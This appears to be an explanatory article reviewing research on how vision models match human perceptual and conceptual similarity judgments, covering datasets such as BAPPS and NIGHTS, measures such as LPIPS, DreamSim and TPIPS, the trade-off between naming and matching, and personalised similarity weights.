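Soft labels capture some of the disagreement between people but not its source. If half of all people group the lemon with the ball and half group it with the banana, the label gives each pair a probability of 0.5. A student that learns this label matches the population as a whole but neither group. The student also gives the same answer in every context, which the researchers list as another limitation.

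They add that human judgment contains errors and contradictions, so perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable. For example, a model trained on people's choices could learn to group whales with fish. That would be right for a model of how people think, but not for one that has to sort animals by species. The mistake would then recur in the machine-made judgments for every whale in a million photographs.

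## What changes when a model is trained on perceptual similarity?

When people compare three pictures of the same kind of lamp, they rely mostly on shape, colour, position and other visible properties. Training a model on judgments like these makes it better at finding a particular item, counting objects and telling where they are, but usually slightly worse at naming flowers, pets and scenes. Training on judgments about small distortions, rather than whole images, makes little difference to these tasks.

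### Two levels of detail

The best-known low-level judgments are in BAPPS, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset. People see a small patch of an image and two distorted copies of it, and choose the copy that looks closer to the original. One copy might be blurry, while the other has altered colours or marks left by compression. In a second task, people say whether a patch and its distorted copy look the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues put the total at about 484,000 judgments in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

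NIGHTS is a collection of mid-level judgments about whole images. It has about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures, each with a reference image and two variations. All three show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects. If the reference shows two lemons on the left of a plate, one variation might show three lemons on the left, and the other might show two on the right. People choose the variation that is more like the reference. The collection includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

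### Why engineers need a measure of looks

A program that compresses a photograph discards some of the data, and its designers want it to keep the details that viewers would notice were gone. To balance file size against how different the result looks, they have to measure that difference. Engineers who train a network to generate or restore images also need a score for how close each output is to a real image, and people can't judge millions of outputs.

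Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how similar they look. A row of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, might have the values 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The picture looks almost the same, but every pixel is now wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1. Replacing the stripes with plain grey (0.5 everywhere) gives an error of only 0.25. A network trained to reduce this error therefore tends to produce blur wherever it is unsure of the detail.

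Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced a better measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), along with BAPPS in 2018. It passes both images through a trained network and compares the network's responses at several layers:

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (xₗₚ − yₗₚ)‖²

Here xₗₚ is the list of numbers that layer l produces for position p in image x, scaled to length 1. Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and wₗ weights each number in the list (⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry). The weights come from fitting the formula to people's choices in BAPPS. A response to fine stripes hardly changes when the stripes move by one pixel, but it disappears when they turn grey.

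LPIPS compares images position by position, which suits two versions of one picture better than two different pictures of a similar scene. In 2023, Stephanie Fu and colleagues built DreamSim to compare different pictures of similar scenes. They fine-tuned networks on NIGHTS and measured the cosine distance between whole-image representations. One version joins the representations of three networks: CLIP, OpenCLIP (a reproduction of CLIP) and DINO, which learned from altered copies of images.

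*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that low-level similarity judgments work better for training networks to reconstruct images, and mid-level ones for finding similar images. Measures trained on BAPPS also depend more on low-level properties such as colour than on meaning, while models trained on NIGHTS seem to respond to both.

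### Fine-tuning on NIGHTS

Sundaram and colleagues wanted to know whether training on NIGHTS makes a model better at anything besides judging similarity. They fine-tuned DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP, SynCLR (which had learned from computer-generated images) and the three-network combination from DreamSim. Training used 13,900 triplets and this loss:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − [d(rejected) − d(chosen)])

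Here d is 1 minus the cosine between a variation and the reference. Suppose the variation people chose is at a distance of 0.20 and the other is at 0.22. The gap is 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect on training.

The researchers then tested the models on other tasks. The scores here are averages over the six models.

| Task | Before | After | Models that improved |
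|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a garment in a shop's photographs (first result correct) | 8.6% | 13.0% | 6 of 6 |
| Counting objects in simple scenes (average error) | 1.11 | 0.89 | 6 of 6 |
| Locating a shape in a plain image | 66% | 84% | 6 of 6 |
| Telling which way a toy faces | 54% | 61% | 6 of 6 |
| Reading digits in house numbers | 68% | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Naming textures | 81% | 78% | 0 of 6 |
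| Naming scenes | 81% | 77% | 0 of 6 |
| Naming flower species | 98% | 95% | 0 of 6 |
| Naming pet breeds | 92% | 89% | 0 of 6 |

The garment test matched 10,990 customer snapshots against 21,438 shop photographs. The combined model improved most, from 13.5% to 23.4%. Models had to recognise the same item in different lighting and poses, so the gains reflect more than an ability to spot nearly identical pictures.

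To estimate the number of objects in a new image, Sundaram and colleagues found the labelled images most similar to it and used their counts. After this training, errors fell on 35 of 36 measures across three collections. The researchers suggest that counting improved because the images in many NIGHTS triplets differ in their number of objects. The models still count poorly in crowded scenes. In one collection, where some images contain hundreds of objects, even the best model was off by about 41 on average.

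The drop for textures is more surprising because texture is a visual property. It suggests that training on appearance helps with the particular visual differences in the triplets, but not with all visual properties.

Two further tasks require information about each part of an image. Segmentation labels every pixel with the kind of thing it belongs to, and depth estimation predicts how far away each point is. For these, the researchers also trained the lists of numbers that represent individual patches. They averaged the lists over the whole image, joined the average to the usual representation and applied the same loss. DINO then improved on all 10 segmentation scores and 17 of 18 depth scores, but DINOv2 improved on only 6 segmentation scores and 10 depth scores.

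Sundaram and colleagues point out that DINOv2 was originally trained on some of the test collections, so further training on other images may have made it less suited to them. This is only a partial explanation, because DINOv2 improved on all six depth scores for one of those collections.

Fine-tuned models were also better at choosing examples for a multimodal language model. The language model classified an image after seeing the three most similar labelled images a vision model could find. Its accuracy improved across four sets of images, including medical pictures of the eye and scenes from a computer game, and a second language model gave similar results.

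### The same procedure with other judgments

Sundaram and colleagues then replaced the NIGHTS triplets with the same number of triplets from other sources and kept the training settings the same. This is the most direct test of whether the choice of judgments matters.

| Source of triplets | What the answers mostly reflect | Effect on counting and garment search |
|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | Appearance of whole images | Largest improvement |
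| BAPPS | Distortions of small patches | Little change |
| ImageNet (two photographs from one category, one from another) | Kind of object | Little change |
| THINGS | Kind of object | Worse overall |

NIGHTS also gave the best results for segmentation and depth, where the other sources often made DINO worse. But on a selection of classification tasks, every source of triplets lowered DINO's accuracy, except that NIGHTS helped it judge pose. BAPPS and ImageNet triplets often lowered accuracy less than NIGHTS did.

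The training data therefore matters a lot, but the datasets differed in more than the kind of similarity. All the raters agreed on every NIGHTS triplet, while people agree on THINGS triplets only about two-thirds of the time, so some of the damage from training on THINGS could come from inconsistent answers. The triplets made from ImageNet labels have no such disagreement, and they did not help either. But the models already separated ImageNet categories well, so many of those triplets probably had zero loss and little effect on the models.

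The method may also have put THINGS at a disadvantage, because its loss lacks the penalties that prevented damage in the gLocal study. AligNet, which also started from THINGS, made DINOv2 much better at identifying pet breeds from one example each, whereas training on NIGHTS lowered its accuracy on pets from 95.9% to 89.7%. The two pet tests used different amounts of labelled data, so their scores aren't comparable, but the gain and the drop fit what training on each set of judgments rewards.

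Garment search improved quickly with training on NIGHTS, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above its original level.

### Learning appearance first

Fine-tuning on NIGHTS changes a model that has already learned to group things by kind. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning with You*, reversed the order. They first trained the image half of a CLIP model on NIGHTS, starting from random weights, and then trained the whole model on 15 million captioned images. They compared it with a model that had only the caption training. The first stage took about 3 hours of processor time and the second about 3,800.

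The researchers tested both models by matching images to category names, without labelled examples. The model trained on NIGHTS first did better on 23 of 29 tests, tied on one and did worse on five. Its accuracy rose from 15.1% to 18.9% on ImageNet, from 11.6% to 17.2% on pet breeds and from 18.7% to 26.7% on flowers. Models had become worse at naming pets and flowers, among other things, when the NIGHTS training came last. Perhaps the model learned from the captions to ignore differences in pose and colour again, but kept some benefit from the NIGHTS training.

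These scores are low by current standards, and the cause of the gain is uncertain. Hu and colleagues note that the random numbers a network starts from can change its ImageNet accuracy by several percentage points, which is about the size of the gain. They also found that the benefits were largest for objects that appear in NIGHTS. The model may therefore have gained from seeing those pictures, regardless of how similar people judged them to be. Training a third model on the same triplets with random answers would help settle this.

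Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned the comparison model on NIGHTS after its caption training. It then agreed with people's NIGHTS choices 91% of the time but lost nearly all its ability to match images to text. In one test, it ranked a correct caption first for 14.2% of images before fine-tuning and 1.3% after. Fine-tuning changed only the image half of the model, so the representations of images moved away from those of their captions. This is consistent with the gains that Sundaram and colleagues found, because their tests compared images with one another or trained a new classifier on the changed representations.

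### Why naming and matching conflict

A good classifier gives a lemon the same name whether it is on the left or the right of a picture. Researchers call this invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when some property of the image changes. Invariance to position, pose and colour makes naming easier, but judgments of appearance depend on those properties.

In an invented example, a network represents each image by two numbers, one for the kind of object and one for its position. Position runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the network multiplies it by a constant g. The reference image has a lemon at 0.2, and the two variations have lemons at 0.3 and 0.9. The kind is the same in all three, so the distances from the reference are 0.1g and 0.7g. The first variation is clearly closer if g is 1, but if g is 0, both distances are 0 and the network can only choose at random.

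A small g makes objects easier to name. Photographs of lemons differ in position, but these differences don't help identify the object as a lemon. Shrinking them brings the lemons closer together, so a classifier needs fewer examples to separate them from tennis balls. Training on NIGHTS enlarges such differences instead. It may move two breeds of dog in the same pose closer together and two poodles in different poses further apart. Sundaram and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the losses on flowers and pets, which is that the fine-tuned models are worse at separating categories that look alike.

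Self-supervised training can build in invariance more directly. A network trained to represent altered copies of a photograph similarly learns to give colour less weight if the copies differ in colour.

A property with a small weight may still be recoverable. If g is 0.01, multiplying by 100 restores the position, but nothing can restore it if g is 0. Results for counting suggest that fine-tuning sometimes changes only the weight. After fine-tuning, errors fell for the method that relied on similar images, which can't use a property that has little weight in the overall similarity. A classifier trained on the models' representations can use such a property, and its accuracy at counting objects in simple scenes was already 83% before fine-tuning and fell to 80% afterwards.

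Another explanation for the difference, from Sundaram and colleagues, is that a classifier's score gives no more credit for being off by one than for being off by five. Both explanations could be right. Reweighting can't explain every gain, though, because a trained classifier also became much better at locating shapes.

The conflict between naming and matching had already appeared in patch judgments. In 2022, Manoj Kumar and colleagues compared many networks trained on ImageNet and found that agreement with people's choices in BAPPS rose with classification accuracy up to a point, then tended to fall. Among modern networks, better classifiers tended to agree less with people. These networks were all trained to name things, and other training on meaning doesn't necessarily harm patch judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that AligNet hardly changed them.

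### A mixture of labels and image modelling

If training on labels leads a network to discard visual detail, adding a second training objective that requires detail might preserve it. Chang Ortega and colleagues tested this by combining discriminative training, in which a network learns to name images, with generative training, in which it learns how probable an image is. They did not train the network on any similarity judgments.

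Their networks use the same outputs to label an image and to estimate how probable the image is. A network gives the image a score for each label. The exponential of each score, divided by the total of the exponentials, is the probability of that label. The total is proportional to the network's estimate of the image's probability. Suppose the only labels are "lemon" and "tennis ball", and a photograph scores 3 and 1 for them. The exponentials are 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability of "lemon" is 88%. Raising both scores by 2 leaves that probability unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the scores, but it multiplies the estimate of the image's probability by 7.4.

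A constant α sets the share of generative training, from 0 (labels only) to 1 (images only). The researchers trained 11 networks for each set of images, raising α by 0.1 each time and keeping the architecture and data the same. Earlier comparisons had usually changed several of these at once. The researchers then compared the networks with people on six tests.

| Test | What the network should match | Best α |
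|---|---|---|
| Patch similarity (BAPPS) | Which distorted patches look closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Gloss | How shiny people find computer-generated surfaces | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | How people's labels for a small photograph are divided | 0.8 |
| Altered images | Which images people name wrongly | About 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape against texture | People's preference for shape | About 0.5–0.6 |
| Useful regions | Which parts of an image help people name it | 0.3 |

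Neither extreme was best on any test, and Chang Ortega and colleagues call the range between them a "sweet spot". On patches, the network with α = 0.6 agreed most with people about which copy was closer. It scored 57.5% at judging whether two patches look the same, just below the 58.4% of the best older network trained only on labels.

The gloss result revises a conclusion from 2021, when Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a network trained on labels. Those two networks had different architectures. The newer test kept the architecture fixed, and training on labels alone beat training on images alone, while an equal mixture beat both. Training on labels discards visual detail only when it doesn't help to tell the classes apart, and the labels here were "high gloss" and "low gloss", so training rewarded the network for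 detecting the property that people were judging.

The other four tests are weaker evidence against purely generative training (α = 1), because they all depend on naming objects, which a network trained that way never learns to do. The preference for shape kept rising as the generative share increased. The best mixed networks chose shape about 70% of the time, and people about 96%. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a patch of texture can be enough to name an object, but that an image also needs a coherent overall shape to be probable.

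They also suggest that the best mixture varies because tasks that depend on the category need more training on labels, while tasks that depend on the details of the image need more generative training. This explanation fits the conflict between naming and matching, but they devised it after seeing the results. It fits the uncertainty test less easily, since that test concerns names and yet its best value of α was the highest of the six. They argue that people disagree most about unusual-looking images, which a generative network is better able to detect. None of the six tests measured conceptual similarity, so the experiment doesn't show which mixture would best match people's choices in THINGS.

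## Can one set of representations serve both kinds?

A model can store what an object looks like and what it is for in the same list of numbers. But if it always compares those lists in the same way, it can match only one kind of similarity when the two conflict. The methods that avoid this problem keep the lists but change how the model compares them, using a picture, a word or a particular person's judgments as a guide.

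### The limit of a single fixed distance

To match judgments of appearance, a model must place the lemon closer to the tennis ball than to the banana, so that d(lemon, ball) < d(lemon, banana). To match judgments of kind, it needs the opposite. If each object has one fixed point and the distance function d never changes, the two inequalities can't both hold, no matter how much data or how many dimensions the model has.

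The limit matters only when the two kinds of similarity disagree, as they do for the lemon, ball and banana. If half the questions about these objects are about appearance and half are about category, a model with a fixed distance measure can get at most half of them right.

Changing the attention weights can change the lemon's nearest neighbour without moving any object, so the fixed points are not the problem. The practical difficulty is specifying which weights a model should use.

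### Setting the weights with a picture

Born and colleagues used a context image to set the weights. Their similarity between images i and j in context c is:

s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ, where A_c = B_cᵀ B_c

Here x̃ᵢ is image i's list of 768 numbers, after a transformation that is the same in every context. A small network computes the matrix B_c from the context image. Multiplying a list by B_c compresses it to 16 or 32 numbers, and s is the dot product of the two shortened lists. If each number stood for a single property, A_c could have the attention weights along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the earlier example of the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart, the picture of a deer raised the similarity between images containing animals and lowered it between images containing vehicles.

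The human data came from an earlier study in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues made six triplets from each trial, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six rejected images, with the central image as context. They measured how often each model left out the rejected image.

| Model | Unchanged | Best fixed transformation | With context |
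|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT (labels) | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Born and colleagues report that context gave a gain of "up to 15%" relative to the fixed transformation, though for two of the models without AligNet training the relative gain was about 17%. In percentage points, context added 7 to 10. The AligNet models hardly improved with another fixed transformation but gained about 9 points from context, which suggests that the fixed distance limited their performance.

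However, the test favours models that use the context. The central image determined which two images people chose, so a model without it lacks the most useful information for predicting their choice. A model could also do well by leaving out whichever image is least like the central one, without comparing the other two with each other. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the two chosen images need not be alike. Someone who sees a lemon in the centre might pick the ball for its shape and the banana because it is fruit. A comparison with the simpler rule of leaving out the least similar image would show how much the changing weights contribute.

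A picture is also an ambiguous instruction. A picture of a lemon, given as context, could mean "compare by colour", "compare by shape" or "compare by kind", and it is hard to think of a picture that means "compare by use".

### Naming the aspect in words

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on written instructions. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, they collected about a million odd-one-out votes, each on a named aspect such as colour, pose or lighting.

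For each triplet of images, a language model wrote three variations on one description and an image generator drew them. For example, one golden retriever might lie in tall grass, another might sit under a grey sky and a third might sit among autumn trees. The first is the odd one out in pose, the second in lighting and the third in background. Five people judged each aspect of each triplet and could answer "can't tell". They also judged which image was most different overall.

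Wang and colleagues used the votes to fine-tune an open model that accepts both images and text, producing TPIPS (text-prompted image perceptual similarity). One version processes both images and the name of the aspect together. Another represents each image separately as a list of numbers and compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which makes it practical for searching large collections. The table gives the results for the second version and the share of people's votes that each model's choice matched.

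| Model | Named aspects | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| Open model before fine-tuning | 58.3% | 60.1% |
| TPIPS | 64.1% | 66.5% |

DreamSim was almost as good as TPIPS at judging overall similarity, but nearly 14 points worse when the question named an aspect. DreamSim uses a single fixed distance, so it gives the same answer whatever the aspect, and the gap is a fair illustration of how much this limits it.

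The version of TPIPS that processes both images together scored 64.7% on named aspects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 55.5%, though neither is now its company's latest model. Gemini scored 62.0% when given all three images at once, as people were.

Two randomly chosen votes on the same question matched 67.5% of the time, which is lower than the noise ceiling, the best score a model could get. If people split four to one, two random votes match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that picks the majority answer matches 80% of the votes. TPIPS therefore has more room to improve than a comparison with the 67.5% figure suggests.

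TPIPS also mixes the kind of object with other aspects. When the aspect was the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to pictures of other pairs of ducks than to pictures of pairs of other things. TPIPS is one model, but it computes a new list of numbers for each image for every aspect, so a search engine would need a separate index for each aspect.

All these aspects are visible in the picture, so the results don't show whether a model can compare objects by typical use or location when asked. DIOR, a method from *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025), might make this possible. It prompts a vision-language model to describe an image in one word with regard to a given condition, and takes the image's representation from the model's response. In principle, the condition could be "typical use". The separate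 judgments of looks, use and place that Kim and colleagues collected would be a good test of the method.

### Do ordinary representations already hold both?

*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes the name of an attribute, such as "colour", and produces a matrix and a list of numbers. A search multiplies the query image's CLIP representation by the matrix, adds the numbers, and finds the closest stored images, whose representations are left unchanged. The transformation can't add information about the query's colour, so if it improves searches by colour, the CLIP representation must already contain that information.

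CLIP's representations contained information about colour, but colour had little influence on their similarities. In a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, the average cosine similarity was 0.76 for pairs of the same colour and 0.72 for pairs of different colours. After the transformation, the averages were 0.19 and −0.02. The probability that a same-colour pair scored higher than a different-colour pair rose from 70% to 99%. The probability that a pair with the same number of objects scored higher than a pair with different numbers rose from 58% to 83%.

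The researchers also tested photographs of people labelled by action and location. The figures below, calculated from their results, show what share of the top five search results matched the query.

| Search by | Same action | Same location |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP similarity | 67% | 61% |
| Action | 98% | 58% |
| Location | 18% | 92% |
| Both, equally weighted | 95% | 68% |

The same stored lists can therefore support very different groupings. Action and location are closer than colour to an object's use and usual place, but they describe what a particular photograph shows. A picture of a racket on a plain background shows neither a game nor a court, so we can't tell from this result whether CLIP has recorded where rackets are usually found.

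The method also needs labelled examples. Six photographs per class were nearly enough for the action and location pictures, but the network works only for the kinds of attribute it was trained on. Even when Fioresi and colleagues left only one colour out of training, the average retrieval score for that colour was 58 out of 100, compared with 94 when training included it and 23 for unchanged CLIP. The score was 92 when the missing colour was green, but only 33 when it was blue.

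Another way to separate the two kinds is to use different layers of a network, since Mahner and colleagues found that VGG-16's earlier layers were more visual. Wang and colleagues built a version of TPIPS that compares responses from several layers, with weights that depend on the aspect. Its agreement with people fell from 63.8% to 59.8% when every aspect had to use the same weights. When they learned only these weights and left the network unchanged, agreement was only 45.6%. Reweighting alone was not enough for these subtler aspects, at least when the comparison went position by position, as in LPIPS.

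A model that serves both purposes also has to keep visual detail that doesn't help identify the object, because no weighting can restore detail that its representations lack.

### Broad and fine agreement are separate

A study of how easily people can understand vision models' features suggests that models that agree with people about conceptual similarity don't also tend to agree with them about perceptual similarity. They should if one representation served both equally well.

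*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested two models trained on labels, plus DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. It used sparse autoencoders to break each model's representations into thousands of simpler features. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

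The researchers then compared these scores with how well each model matched three sets of similarity judgments. The table gives the correlations across the six models. The second column is about how well people's descriptions fitted the pictures.

| Similarity judgments | Locating features | Describing features |
|---|---|---|
| THINGS (broad) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Levels, broad | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Levels, fine | 0.20 | 0.26 |
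| NIGHTS (fine) | −0.41 | −0.47 |

Models that agreed with people about broad kinds tended to have features that people could understand, but agreement on fine differences showed no such link. The models' ranking on THINGS closely followed their ranking by how well people could understand their features, while their ranking on NIGHTS ran against it. These correlations imply that the THINGS and NIGHTS rankings correlated at no more than about 0.1, a difference that a single score for "agreement with people" would hide.

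Six models are very few, and of the fifteen correlations that the researchers calculated for similarity judgments, only those with THINGS were statistically significant. The results on fine judgments may also be weak because the models hardly differ, in which case their order may be mostly chance. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), an earlier report of the work, described fine agreement as uniformly high across models.

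The study also does not show that improving one kind of agreement harms the other, because none of the six models had been trained on similarity judgments. AligNet training improved agreement on both broad and fine triplets in Levels.

### Different judges, different weights

People can disagree about the lemon even when they all answer the same question. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more similar. Of the 399 comparisons that more than one person judged, only 29% were unanimous. None of the 75 comparisons with eleven or more judges was unanimous. The pairs were random, so many questions had no obvious answer. The study didn't measure whether people would repeat their own answers, so it can't distinguish lasting differences between people from guesses.

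Some of the differences between people last. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) used ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to test whether people share the same dimensions and differ only in how they weight them. In one dataset, 1,682 people had each arranged 20 faces by similarity over many trials. A model with personal weights predicted arrangements it had not been fitted to better than the average of other people's arrangements did (correlations of 0.34 and 0.30). When the model was fitted to separate sets of a person's trials, its estimates of what was distinctive about that person also agreed well (0.77).

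Personal weights were generally sufficient for faces. For ratings of artworks, some people's weights had the opposite sign, and 28% of raters went against the average preference for abstract or figurative work. Opposite signs are less likely with similarity, since a negative weight on colour would mean that two objects seem more alike because their colours differ.

Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, used similarity judgments from eight people who had arranged the same 100 photographs of everyday scenes. For each person, they multiplied each of DreamSim's 1,792 numbers by a weight fitted to that person's arrangement, then tested the result on photographs left out of the fitting. The average correlation with the person's own judgments rose from 0.245 to 0.314, and it rose for all eight people.

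Part of this gain may come from fitting the weights to the task rather than to the person, because DreamSim was trained on triplets of generated images. But the weights did capture personal differences, since pairs of people who arranged the photographs in similar ways also had similar personal models (correlation 0.77).

Chong and colleagues then used DreamSim's similarities as a training target for models that predict each person's brain activity. The last column below shows whether people who make similar judgments also have similar models.

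| Training target | Match to the person's own judgments | Match to who judges like whom |
|---|---|---|
| No similarity target | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| General DreamSim | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| Personal DreamSim | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The general target brought the models closer to people's judgments but didn't reproduce the differences between people. The personal target did both, although the evidence about differences comes from only eight people, who form 28 pairs.

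Averaging removes these differences from the training target. Suppose half of a group gives knowledge 10% of the weight and the other half gives it 90%. In the earlier worked example, their average similarities are the same as those of a group in which everyone gives knowledge 50%, so a model trained on the averages gets the same data from either group.

Learning personal weights may not take much data. Higashi's model needed only 10 to 20 judgments from each person, though none of the ten datasets covered similarity between everyday objects.
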